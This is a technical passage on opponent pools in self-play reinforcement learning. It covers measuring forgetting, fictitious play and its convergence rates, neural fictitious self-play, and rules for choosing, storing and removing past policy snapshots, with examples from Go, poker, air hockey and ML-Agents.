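Old snapshots widen the range of play the learner faces if they played moves that the current version has dropped, but they cannot prepare it for an attack that no version ever tried. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues argue that a learner has to meet opponents whose behaviour is new to it, as well as beat the ones it knows.

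### Testing for forgetting

To measure forgetting, researchers can save snapshots during training and have the current learner play all of them again. If $w_t(k)$ is the learner's win rate at time $t$ against snapshot $k$, its worst result is

$$\min_k w_t(k)$$

A learner's average win rate can hide a serious failure against one opponent. If it wins 95 per cent of its games against each of 19 snapshots but only 20 per cent against the twentieth, its average is still about 91 per cent.

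A low worst result shows forgetting only if the learner once did better against that snapshot. The tester therefore also needs win rates from earlier in training, and can report the largest fall from the best earlier result:

$$\max_k \left[\, \max_{s \le t} w_s(k) - w_t(k) \,\right]$$

Chance affects these measures more than it affects an average. Suppose the learner is even with 20 snapshots and plays 100 games against each. The lowest of the 20 measured win rates will typically be around 41 per cent, even though the learner is no weaker against that snapshot than against the others. Measuring the worst pairing again with new games removes this bias.

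Testing the learner against saved snapshots also covers only its own past versions. It can do well against them and still lose to a new kind of opponent, so a fuller test adds outside players or adversaries trained to beat it.

### Pools against retrained adversaries and unchanging players

Qin and colleagues used both of these additional tests. They propose an expanding model. Whenever a new opponent arrives, the program freezes the existing networks and trains a new one, while a selector network learns which network should choose the move in each situation. Since the old networks never change, new training can't overwrite them. They compared this model with ordinary networks trained with and without pools.

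Treasure Hunting, one of the paper's two main test games, is played on an 8×8 grid with random walls. Each player sees at most 13 squares around it. Picking up a treasure earns 1 point, or 2 if the player already holds one. A player who runs into the opponent while carrying a treasure loses the treasure and 2 points. The two players' scores always add up to zero.

For each saved model, the researchers trained ten new adversaries to exploit it. Each adversary trained until its results levelled off or it had played 300,000 games. The researchers then estimated the model's exploitability from how much it lost to these adversaries.

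The other game, Mini-RTS, is a small real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build troops and fight on a map they can only partly see. It comes with two built-in players that follow fixed rules. A human won 90 per cent of 20 games against one and 50 per cent against the other. None of the models trained against these built-in players, so games against them tested how the models did against unfamiliar opponents.

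| Model | Opponents in training | Losses to new adversaries in Treasure Hunting | Win rate against built-in players in Mini-RTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Latest version only | Fluctuated | Fell |
| Single network with opponent pool | Up to 10 stored opponents, drawn uniformly | Shrank as the pool grew | Fell |
| Pools on both sides | Stored policies, drawn uniformly | Remained vulnerable | Fell |
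| Expanding model | Up to 10 stored opponents, drawn uniformly | Shrank, slightly better than the single network with a pool | Little or no fall |

In Treasure Hunting, the single network's performance rose and fell during training when it had no opponent pool, which Qin and colleagues attribute to forgetting. Adding a pool made progress steadier, but the overall level was similar. They suggest that the network's depth helped the version without a pool reach that level. When both sides had pools, the player was a mixture that used one stored policy throughout each game, and new adversaries could exploit it.

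AlphaGo stored copies of the learner itself, but in the single-network version of these pools, each stored opponent was a policy trained to beat the learner at a particular stage. Opponents trained to find weaknesses should give harder practice, so the results may overstate how much a pool of the learner's past copies would help.

The Mini-RTS results are less favourable to pools. The built-in players never change, so a learner that has learned to beat them should, as Qin and colleagues put it, be able to do so "once and for all". Instead, the win rates of every model except the expanding ones dropped noticeably during training, with or without a pool. Each experiment used only three random seeds, but the drops appeared in all three non-expanding designs.

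Networks trained with pools didn't do better in direct matches either. A variant of the expanding model, in which both sides learn at the same time, won 51.9 per cent of its games against the network trained without a pool, 52.2 per cent against the single network with a pool and 53.5 per cent against the version with pools on both sides. The differences are small, but the network without a pool came closest to an even match.

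Qin and colleagues interpret the falling win rates as forgetting, though the models had never trained against the built-in players, so the skill they lost was one they had picked up in other games. Practice against the pool could preserve the skills needed to beat its members, but it could not directly preserve skills that only the built-in players tested.

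## Why playing a mixture of past versions can help

An opponent pool changes the quantity that training increases. Let $u(\pi, \pi')$ be the expected result of policy $\pi$ against policy $\pi'$, and let $q_k$ be the probability of drawing snapshot $\pi_k$ from a pool of $K$ snapshots. The learner's objective is its expected result averaged over the draw:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, u(\pi_\theta, \pi_k)$$

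Uniform sampling sets every $q_k$ to $1/K$. In latest-only self-play, the sum has only one term, and the opponent is a copy of the learner that the program replaces after every update.

The gradient of $J$ is the weighted average of the gradients against each snapshot, so training favors changes that help on average across the pool. Suppose a change would raise the learner's win rate by 10 percentage points against the newest of ten snapshots and lower it by 2 points against each of the other nine. Latest-only self-play would make that change. With uniform sampling, the change would lower the average win rate by 0.8 points, so training would move the learner in the opposite direction.

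The pool objective also favours a change that gains 3 points against nine snapshots and loses 20 against the tenth, because the average still rises by 0.7 points. Any correction has to come after the flawed version joins the pool. Later versions can then gain by exploiting its weakness, and they join the pool in turn. Fictitious play is the classical model of this process.

### Fictitious play

George Brown introduced fictitious play in 1951 as a way to compute equilibria of two-player zero-sum games. In each round, both players look at how often the opponent has made each move so far and play a best response to those frequencies. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, both players can follow the same sequence, so one history is enough:

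$$\pi_{t+1} \in \text{BR}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \pi_k\right)$$

BR stands for the set of best responses. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) presents this as a small change to the procedure that cycled in the previous section, in which the player responds to the opponent's average strategy instead of the latest one.

*OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, notes that the average policy in fictitious play is equivalent to weighting all previous best responses equally. Sampling uniformly from a pool that keeps every version also weights those versions equally. A program that repeatedly trained the learner to a best response against such a pool, then saved it to the pool, would be running fictitious play.

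### Twelve rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose the throws so far include $R$ rocks, $P$ papers and $S$ scissors. Against that history, rock would have earned $S - P$ points, paper $R - S$ and scissors $P - R$. The player throws whichever has the highest score. In the table below, ties go to rock first, then paper, then scissors.

| Round | Rock's score | Paper's score | Scissors' score | Throw | Totals after the round (R, P, S) | Exploitability of the average |
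|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −3 | 1 | 2 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | 0.40 |
| 6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | 2 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0 | −2 | 2 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1 | −3 | 2 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 |
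| 10 | 2 | −4 | 2 | Rock | 2, 3, 5 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 2 | −3 | 1 | Rock | 3, 3, 5 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Rock | 4, 3, 5 | 0.17 |

After twelve rounds, the average is 33 per cent rock, 25 per cent paper and 42 per cent scissors, which is fairly close to the even mixture, but the latest policy is still "always throw rock", which loses every game to paper.

The player still cycles through the three throws, but more and more slowly. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact pattern: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. The runs grow because each round of rock leaves rock's score unchanged and raises paper's by only one point, while paper starts each new run of rock further behind rock.

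After 900 rounds, the totals are 280 rocks, 300 papers and 320 scissors, and the exploitability of the average is 0.022. The player then throws rock 61 times in a row. At the end of each full cycle, the exploitability is $2/(3\sqrt{t})$ after $t$ rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

### How fast the average improves

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies in fictitious play converge to the set of Nash equilibria in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The proof implies only a very slow rate. As Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, state it, the gap to equilibrium after $t$ rounds is at most of order

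$$t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$$

when the players have $m$ and $n$ moves. With ten moves each, the exponent is 1/18, and a tenfold improvement could take $10^{18}$ times as many rounds.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was $t^{-1/2}$ in all games, as it is in rock-paper-scissors. Daskalakis and Pan found the first counterexample, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In their game, with $n$ moves per player, the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/n}$. But this requires an adversary to break ties between equally good moves in the most harmful way, using a rule that changes over time. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) argues that a version of the conjecture that specifies how players break ties is likely to be true. The rate in Daskalakis and Pan's game is $t^{-1/2}$ when players break ties in a fixed order.

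Wang disproved this version too, using a game with ten moves per player. In this game, no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$. Nine of the moves form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Fictitious play stays in one copy for a long time, then moves to the next, and the payoffs between copies cancel the progress made in the others. Each time fictitious play enters a copy, it behaves as if it had just started.

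Abernethy and colleagues extended the idea in November 2026 by constructing, for every whole number $k \geq 2$, a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ moves per player and a gap that shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after the first round. They checked the construction with the proof checker Lean. In their game with 20 moves per player, the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/4}$, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. No single power of $t$ therefore works for all games, and it is still unknown which kinds of game have Karlin's rate.

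Step size also matters. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a result that fictitious play converges at a rate of $1/t$ in continuous time, where the average moves smoothly towards the best response. When play proceeds in separate rounds, the average overshoots and has to come back.

These slow games are artificial, and none of the results gives a useful convergence rate for Go. A "move" in the theorem is a complete plan for the whole game. A program choosing between two options in each of 1,000 positions would have $2^{1000}$ such plans, so Robinson's bound is meaningless in practice.

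### The average and the last policy

Robinson's theorem is about the average of all past policies, but AlphaGo's developers kept the last one. In rock-paper-scissors, the average becomes nearly unexploitable, while the last policy has an exploitability of 1, the maximum possible, in every round.

The same limit applies beyond fictitious play. The replicator dynamic from the previous section belongs to no-regret learning, a large family of methods whose average result approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues report the same difference between the average and current policy for a broad class of these methods.

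To play the average of AlphaGo's past versions, its developers would have had to keep the whole pool and draw one snapshot at random before each game. This would probably have produced a weaker player. In a long run of fictitious play, the weight of any early mistake shrinks towards zero, but AlphaGo's pool had only about 20 snapshots, so each would have played about 5 per cent of the games. The finished network beat the first snapshot more than 80 per cent of the time. Averaging mainly helps when versions differ in style, so the newest is the natural one to keep when they differ mostly in skill.

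### Other departures from the theorem

Fictitious play adds an exact best response in every round. AlphaGo's learner made 500 gradient updates between snapshots, which is unlikely to have brought it close to a best response in a game as complex as Go. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) lists reinforcement learning's slow progress towards a best response as one of two main obstacles to combining it with fictitious play.

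A later version of the theory, Leslie and Collins's "generalised weakened" fictitious play, allows each new policy to fall short of a best response by some amount $\epsilon_t$, as long as $\epsilon_t$ shrinks to zero over time. The weight $\alpha_t$ of each new policy in the average must also shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the weights add up to infinity. The weight $1/t$ in ordinary fictitious play meets both conditions.

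Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, explain why a limited amount of learning per round might be enough. If a policy falls short of a best response to the old average by $\epsilon$, and then enters the average with weight $\alpha$, it falls short of a best response to the new average by at most

$$\epsilon + \alpha\,(R - \epsilon)$$

where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoff. In Go, $R$ is 2. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the new shortfall is at most 1.05 if the policy is the second member of a uniform pool ($\alpha = 1/2$), but 0.195 if it is the twentieth ($\alpha = 1/20$). As the pool grows, each addition changes the problem less and the learner has less to make up. Heinrich and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of computation per round guarantees convergence.

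AlphaGo's sparse snapshots depart less from fictitious play than they seem to. If the program had saved a snapshot after every update, consecutive members of the pool would have been almost identical, and none would have had time to approach a best response to the pool. The long interval between snapshots allows that time but limits the number of rounds. AlphaGo's schedule allowed for 20. Even in rock-paper-scissors, which has only three moves, the average strategy still has an exploitability of 0.15 after 20 rounds of exact fictitious play.

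The learner was also a single neural network, which can forget what it learned earlier. In fictitious play, a player computes each best response from scratch using a complete record of past play, so earlier play affects the response only through the counts in that record. In pool training, the snapshots preserve the past policies exactly, so forgetting affects only how well the learner responds to them.

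### Why the gap matters less in Go

Go is a game of perfect information, so with unlimited computing power one could work backwards from the final positions, find the best move in each earlier position, and obtain an optimal policy that never needs to randomise. The last policy of a training run could therefore be optimal in Go, whereas a pure best response is never optimal in rock-paper-scissors.

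Responding only to the opponent's latest policy cycles in rock-paper-scissors, but it converges to equilibrium in finite zero-sum games of perfect information if the best responses are exact. Heinrich and Silver note this convergence in the appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*. The same backward argument explains why. After one round, each player chooses correctly wherever one move remains, whatever the opponent does. After the next round, the choices one move earlier are also correct, because they respond to correct final moves. A game that lasts at most 150 moves would be solved after about 150 rounds.

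However, this needs a best response that is correct in every position, including those that neither current policy would reach, and AlphaGo's learner saw only the positions that came up in its games. Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that imperfect Go policies can form cycles. Because an optimal deterministic policy exists, a developer who keeps only the last policy gives up nothing in principle, but latest-only self-play is not guaranteed to find that optimal policy.

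### Training a network to play the average

Poker is different because players hide their cards and have to bluff unpredictably. The policy worth having is the average of the past versions, but storing hundreds of networks and drawing one for each game is clumsy. Heinrich and colleagues proposed fictitious self-play, in which the program learns a single policy that plays like the average.

Averaging policies over a long game takes some care. Suppose a player draws one of two policies with equal probability before each game. The first reaches a certain position in 90 per cent of its games and always raises there. The second reaches it in 10 per cent and always folds. Whenever the player is in that position, it has usually drawn the first policy, so it raises 90 per cent of the time. Simply averaging the two policies' probabilities in the position would give 50 per cent. The correct formula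 weights each policy by how likely its own choices are to lead there:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\, x_k(s)\, \pi_k(a \mid s)}{\sum_k \lambda_k\, x_k(s)}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the probability of drawing policy $k$, and $x_k(s)$ is the product of the probabilities that policy $k$ gives to its own moves on the way to $s$. Heinrich and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging on Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with a six-card deck. In five runs of 400,000 iterations each, the correct average reliably came much closer to equilibrium.

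A program can learn the correct average without computing these weights. It plays whole games with the past policies, records their moves, and trains a model to imitate them. Policies that reach a position more often supply more examples from it. Fictitious self-play combines this imitation with reinforcement learning, which finds an approximate best response to the opponents' average. In a simplified version of the last betting round of Texas Hold'em, with realistic assumptions about the players' hands, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.11 after 30 seconds. The exact method, which visits every state of the game, was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. In six-card Leduc, the exact method was clearly better because visiting every state of such a small game takes little computation.

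Neural fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, gives each player two neural networks. One learns a best response from stored games. The other, called the average network, learns to imitate the moves that the first has made throughout training. In each game, the player follows the best response with probability 0.1, which supplies new moves to imitate, and otherwise follows the average network. The average network's memory uses reservoir sampling, a rule for replacing old entries that gives every recorded move the same chance of being in the memory, much as a uniform pool gives every past policy the same chance of being chosen as an opponent.

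Heinrich and Silver's method reached an exploitability of 0.06 in Leduc poker. When they replaced its reservoir with a memory of only recent moves, training diverged. They also tested DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, and trained a second network to record DQN's average play. This average did not influence the games. Neither DQN's latest policy nor its average approached equilibrium, so averaging a training run afterwards is not enough. In fictitious play, each new policy also has to play against the average, and Heinrich and Silver credit the slowly changing opponents for the more stable learning.

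They then trained the method on two-player Limit Texas Hold'em and played it against the three best programs from a 2014 computer poker competition. It lost to them by 13.6, 17.4 and 52.1 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750. In these matches, the program always chose the average network's most likely move. Against the one opponent used to track training, this lost about 20 thousandths per hand, compared with about 50 when sampling moves from the average network. But a result against one fixed program doesn't measure exploitability, and a poker player who never randomises may be easy for a new opponent to exploit.

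### Frozen opponents before AlphaGo

Developers used frozen opponents long before neural networks reached this size. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Both judged positions by a weighted sum of features, such as control of the centre. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta's stayed fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received a copy of its weights. After Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a dead end. In modern terms, Beta was an opponent pool with one member.

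McAllester (2017) connects the two programs in the lecture slides *AlphaGo*, noting that Samuel observed cycles in the weights and that playing a mixture of earlier versions may prevent them. Samuel's weights did fluctuate. In the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and some of them alternated in first place. But Samuel attributed this mainly to other faults: Alpha learned too much from Beta's bad moves, new features entered the sum too often, and credit went to the wrong positions.

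In the second series of tests, Beta copied Alpha's weights only after Alpha had won a majority of games, and for part of the time a programming error prevented any copying. Learning became far more stable, though somewhat slower at first. Keeping the same opponent for longer may have helped, but Samuel had also fixed the other faults, so the tests don't isolate its effect.

Keeping many old opponents came later, in competitive co-evolution. This method improves a population of players by copying, with random changes, those that do best in games against other evolving players. In 1997 Rosin and Belew introduced the "hall of fame", which saves good players from earlier generations as test opponents for later ones. They tried it on Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses.

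In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) consider such an archive certain to produce progress against past opponents, but not against all possible opponents. They cite a 1998 experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which simulated predator and prey robots evolved against every member of a hall of fame. The robots became steadily better against their predecessors but were less effective than robots evolved without the archive. Simione and Nolfi attribute this to early convergence on mediocre solutions and to overfitting to the archive, whose members were too alike. AlphaGo's developers wanted to avoid the same problem, except that their concern was overfitting to the current policy rather than to the pool.

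Their own remedy resembles testing on held-out data in ordinary machine learning. Each side has 80 robots, and ten of them evolve against ten opponents chosen from the other side. The program then ranks the old and new robots by their results against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80. A robot that improved against its ten training opponents but got worse against the other 70 is likely to drop out. To choose the ten opponents, the program groups the opponents by which robots do well against them and takes the strongest from each group.

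## Which versions to store and for how long

A large pool can still offer little variety. Simione and Nolfi attributed one archive's poor results partly to its members being too similar. In the framework of Hernandez and colleagues, the curator, or gate, determines which versions the pool contains, and the program draws opponents only from that pool.

### How often to save a snapshot

Most systems save a snapshot at a fixed interval. At one extreme, the Connect Four learner in *BRExIt* (2022) saved a copy after every episode, in runs of up to 600,000 episodes. At the other, *Syllabus* (2024) trained players of a simple laser-tag game for 4,000 updates and saved a copy every 800. Developers measure training in different units, so intervals are easiest to compare as a share of the whole run.

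| System | Interval | Share of the run | Snapshots by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BRExIt* | 1 of 600,000 episodes | 0.0002% | 600,000 |
| Hammar and Stadler | 50 of 10,000 iterations | 0.5% | 200 |
| Rho and colleagues, boxing | 1,000 of 70,000 updates | 1.4% | 70 |
| Rho and colleagues, other games | 2,000 of 70,000 updates | 2.9% | 35 |
| AlphaGo | 500 of 10,000 iterations | 5% | 20 |
| *Syllabus* | 800 of 4,000 updates | 20% | 5 |

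If the interval between saves is very short, the pool fills with near-copies. In one experiment, Hernandez and colleagues added a copy after every episode, but by their figures the learner's weights changed only about 100 times in 12,800 episodes, so the pool received about 128 identical copies of each version. If nothing is removed from the pool, these duplicates waste storage but do little other harm, because each version has about the same number of copies and so about the same chance of being the opponent. Duplicates matter much more when the pool's size is limited, because a pool that holds only the last 25 copies would usually contain just one version of the learner.

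If versions are saved too far apart, the pool can miss strategies that the learner used only briefly. Suppose the learner picks up a trick around update 600 and drops it by update 900. A program that saves every 500 updates has the versions from updates 500 and 1,000, and neither plays the trick. The learner gets no more practice against it and may forget how to counter it, and games against the pool won't reveal this. Saving every 100 updates would have captured about three versions that used the trick.

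*Syllabus* found no difference between latest-only self-play and two ways of sampling from its pool, and suggests that longer training might show one. But the test opponent moved at random, and a random player is unlikely to exploit weaknesses caused by forgetting, so the result is weak evidence about whether 20 per cent is too long.

### Which versions get in

The simplest rule is to add every snapshot to the pool. This includes versions saved while the policy was temporarily playing worse, and the learner then spends games beating opponents from which it learns little.

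Some methods store a player only after it passes a test, while others store players at fixed intervals. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022), a study of the video game Pong, tried both. One method added the current player to the pool every 250,000 steps, whatever its strength. In the other, the learner played only its immediate predecessor and replaced it after averaging more than 15 points over ten matches. Qin and colleagues combined a test with a limit on training games in their treasure-hunting game. They stopped training a player and stored its policy once its wins exceeded its losses by 20 per cent of the last 6,000 games, or after 100,000 games if it hadn't passed by then. Without the limit, a learner that couldn't pass would hold up training indefinitely.

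An entry test that requires each new version to beat its predecessor can discard versions worth storing. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with equal probability is unexploitable, but it averages 0 against every opponent and so would never pass. "Always throw paper" passes easily if its predecessor always throws rock. The test therefore favors versions that exploit one opponent and rejects a version that is as strong as its predecessor but plays in a different style.

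The results are also very sensitive to the threshold. Hernandez and colleagues trained a learner for about 12,000 episodes on a version of rock-paper-scissors with ten throws per game, in which players remember the last three. The learner entered the pool when its win rate over a set number of recent games reached a threshold. The table gives the final size of the pool, including the initial untrained policy.

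| Required win rate | Measured over 30 games | Measured over 45 games |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 332 | not run |
| 70% | 294 | 112 |
| 75% | 139 | 19 |
| 80% | 118 | 1 |
| 85% | 1 | not run |

The loosest test admitted a policy every 36 episodes on average, barely more than the 30 games the test requires. Under the strictest test, the learner played the untrained policy for the whole run. Hernandez and colleagues explain that this policy plays nearly at random, which is close to the equilibrium, so the learner has almost nothing to exploit.

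Luck may explain why the same 80 per cent threshold produced 118 policies with the 30-game test but only one with the 45-game test. An evenly matched player wins at least 80 per cent of 30 games about once in 1,400 tries, but at least 80 per cent of 45 games only about once in 30,000. Passing the test once by luck would have been enough to add a second, less random policy, which later versions could learn to beat.

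### Which versions leave

Some developers keep every policy. Hammar and Stadler set a limit of 100,000 policies, but their runs added only 200, so none were removed. Even with this complete history, the attacker's win rate swung more and more widely in the scenario where the computer network had weak defences.

When a pool reaches its size limit, the simplest rule is to drop the oldest member. The Pong pool was a queue of five versions, which covered the last 1.25 million steps. With this rule, the learner may start losing to old versions again. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by letting a learner play only the newer half of its history. Versions that fell out of that half never returned as opponents, so they were in effect deleted from training. The learner usually beat the versions in the newer half but lost to those just outside it. When it played its full history instead, each version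 beat most of its predecessors. The published results come from one run of each kind, though the researchers describe them as typical of many.

Another rule is to replace a random member. In a pool of 25, each stored version has a 24/25 chance of surviving each replacement, so half of any group is gone after about 17 additions. A few old versions last much longer than they would in a queue, but the pool still favours recent ones.

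*Reservoir sampling*, the rule that neural fictitious self-play applies to recorded moves, gives every snapshot the same chance of being in the pool. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a test environment based on a fighting game, uses it to store snapshots. For a pool with $N$ places, the procedure is:

```
for t = 1, 2, 3, ...:              # t counts the snapshots taken so far
    new = frozen copy of the learner
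    if t <= N:
        put new in place t
    else:
        j = random whole number from 1 to t
        if j <= N:
            put new in place j, deleting the version there
        else:
            discard new
```

After $t$ snapshots, each has probability $N/t$ of being in the pool. To see why, take snapshot number $s$, which arrives after the pool is full. It enters if the random number is at most $N$, which has probability $N/s$. When the next snapshot arrives, the program deletes number $s$ only if it draws that one place out of $s+1$ numbers, so number $s$ survives with probability $s/(s+1)$. The same reasoning applies to every later arrival, and the product collapses:

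$$\frac{N}{s}\cdot\frac{s}{s+1}\cdot\frac{s+1}{s+2}\cdots\frac{t-1}{t}=\frac{N}{t}$$

The first $N$ snapshots always enter the pool. The probability that one of them is still there after $t$ snapshots is the product of its survival probabilities at each later step, from $N/(N+1)$ to $(t-1)/t$. This equals $N/t$, the same as for later snapshots. Age makes no difference to this probability because later snapshots were less likely to enter but have faced fewer replacements.

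For a pool with 25 places, the chances of finding a given version there after 200 snapshots are:

| Removal rule | 1st snapshot | 100th | 190th | 200th (newest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Replace at random | 0.08% | 1.7% | 66% | 100% |
| Reservoir sampling | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Drawing uniformly from a reservoir therefore gives each past version the same overall chance of being chosen as drawing from the full history would. This meets the requirement of fictitious play with a fixed amount of storage. However, the newest version is usually missing from the reservoir, so *FootsiesGym* adds separate games against the current policy.

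### A pool for robot air hockey

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024) describes an entry in a 2023 competition in which two simulated robot arms play air hockey against each other. The program adds a frozen copy of the learner to the opponent pool every 1,000 episodes. Once the pool has 25 members, each new copy replaces a random member.

Orsula first trained three agents with different rewards, each starting with a pool that contained only the organisers' baseline player. All three lost 1 point for conceding a goal. For scoring, the aggressive agent gained 1 point, the balanced agent 2/3 of a point, and the defensive agent nothing. Orsula then trained a new balanced agent from scratch. Its pool started with 25 players, made up of the baseline player and eight checkpoints of each style, so it faced varied and competent opponents from the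 first episode.

Because the pool was already full, the agent's first snapshot replaced one of the original 25 opponents. If none of them were protected from replacement, about nine would have remained after 25,000 episodes and probably none after 100,000. The three styles would then have shaped mainly early training.

To test the value of self-play, Orsula trained another agent against the baseline player alone. It beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1 over 20 matches, while the self-play agent won by only 6.1 to 0.2. But when the two agents met, the self-play agent won by 14.3 to 0.7. Neither had trained against the other, so the self-play agent had learned something more general. The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from random replacement or from the mixture of styles, since the other agent trained against a single opponent that never changed.

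### Players from outside

The baseline player in Orsula's pool isn't a version of any learner. Hernandez and colleagues' definition of self-play excludes such players. They can make moves that no snapshot ever tried, which helps with the blind spots that a learner shares with its past versions.

With uniform sampling, a single outside opponent appears less often as the pool grows, so some developers reserve a share of the games for outsiders. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a badminton simulation, gave hand-written players 5 per cent of the games in the first half of training and 10 per cent in the second. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a system for a card game, has an option that sets a minimum share for fixed opponents. The share should stay modest, given how badly Orsula's baseline-only agent did against an unfamiliar opponent. Once an outsider is in the pool, it is also no longer an independent test of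 the learner's strength.

### The cost of a large pool

Stored networks take up little disk space. Orsula's model has 9.7 million parameters, so 25 copies at four bytes per parameter take up about a gigabyte. Saving a snapshot every ten iterations, the interval in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), uses space faster, but disks are large enough to hold the snapshots.

Running the networks is harder than storing them because every opponent in use has to fit in the graphics processor's memory, so Rho and colleagues let groups of games share an opponent. In their fencing game, each of the ten groups keeps its opponent for 200 updates. The program therefore makes only 100 draws in the 2,000 updates between snapshots, and most of a pool of thousands would go unused.

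Computing time rises further if the program has to measure how the stored policies do against each other. A pool of 332 policies has about 55,000 pairs. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiment, the run that produced this pool took more than two days, compared with four minutes for the run whose pool stayed at one policy. The longer run spent 95 per cent of its time calculating an equilibrium from the table of win rates, and the program used this equilibrium to choose opponents.

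### One network for a whole population

Separate networks also have to relearn the same basic skills if each starts from scratch. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022), in *NeuPL*, instead train one network to represent many different policies. The network receives the state of the game and a description of the mixture of opponents it should try to beat. Changing the description changes how the network plays without changing its weights.

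This method calculates an equilibrium mixture of the existing policies and creates a distinct new policy only if the latest one is part of that mixture. Liu and colleagues tested it on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around collecting items on a map they can only partly see. Allowing more than eight policies added little, and the number of distinct ones levelled off at 12 even when there was room for more. They suggest that reliable ways to exploit the existing policies had become too hard to find.

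A population of eight policies in one network beat populations of eight separately trained networks, even when the separate networks had twice as many updates. This seems to be because the policies in one network share skills. Learners that inherited parts of the trained network beat a mixture of the first four policies, but a learner that started from random weights failed to do so.

Unlike frozen snapshots, however, these policies all change when their shared weights change, so training one can damage another. Qin and colleagues' expanding model avoids this by freezing its older parts, but it grows with every policy it adds. They stopped at ten policies in their larger games and 40 in a small poker game, because a larger collection needs more training data and a more complex selector.

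### Settings in a public toolkit

ML-Agents, a toolkit for training players in the Unity game engine, leaves most of these choices to the engineer. Unity's *Training Configuration File* lists the following settings for self-play, along with one for how often the learner plays the latest version:

| Setting | Meaning | Default | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| `save_steps` | Steps between snapshots | 20,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
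| `window` | Snapshots in the pool | 10 | 5 to 30 |
| `swap_steps` | Opponent's steps before the program swaps it for another | 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| `team_change` | Steps before the other team starts learning | 5 × `save_steps` | 4 to 10 × `save_steps` |

Snapshots enter the pool without being tested, and the oldest is always removed first. The pool therefore covers the last `save_steps` times `window` steps, or 200,000 by default. That is 40 per cent of a run of 500,000 steps, the default length, but only 2 per cent of a run of 10 million, the top of the typical range. Lengthening the run without changing the other settings therefore produces a pool of similar policies. Even the highest typical values, 100,000 steps and 30 snapshots, cover only 30 per cent of a 10-million-step run.

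According to Unity, a small set of similar, slowly changing opponents makes learning more stable. A more varied set is harder to beat and may need more training, but can produce a more robust policy. Keeping one opponent for longer also makes learning more stable, but risks overfitting to that opponent.

The `team_change` setting matters most when the two sides have different roles, such as strikers and a goalkeeper, and take turns learning. With the defaults, each side saves five snapshots per turn, so a window of ten snapshots covers its last two turns. If the turn length doubles and the window stays at ten, the pool holds snapshots from the last turn only.

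## Uniform sampling and recency windows

Uniform sampling gives every snapshot in the pool the same chance of being the next opponent, so it needs no ratings. A rule based on win rates needs about 100 recent games against each opponent to estimate the win rate to within 10 percentage points. For a pool of 100 snapshots, that means 10,000 games, and the learner keeps changing while they are played.

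Uniform sampling also keeps every stored opponent in training, so a learner that starts losing to one of them will meet it again and can recover. It comes close to fictitious play because it weights all past versions equally. The Connect Four learner in *BRExIt* draws opponents uniformly from its whole history to prevent forgetting and cycling. *BRExIt* calls this effective for relatively simple games but doesn't compare it with another sampling rule. Some systems that use win rates to choose opponents still make a share of their draws uniformly, such as *Alpha-Kitten*, where the share is 30 per cent.

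### What easy games cost

The drawback of uniform sampling is that a learner that keeps improving plays more and more of its games against opponents it already beats. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as time wasted on past versions that are too weak or too strong to teach the learner anything. About 83 per cent of AlphaGo's opponents probably came from the first half of its training.

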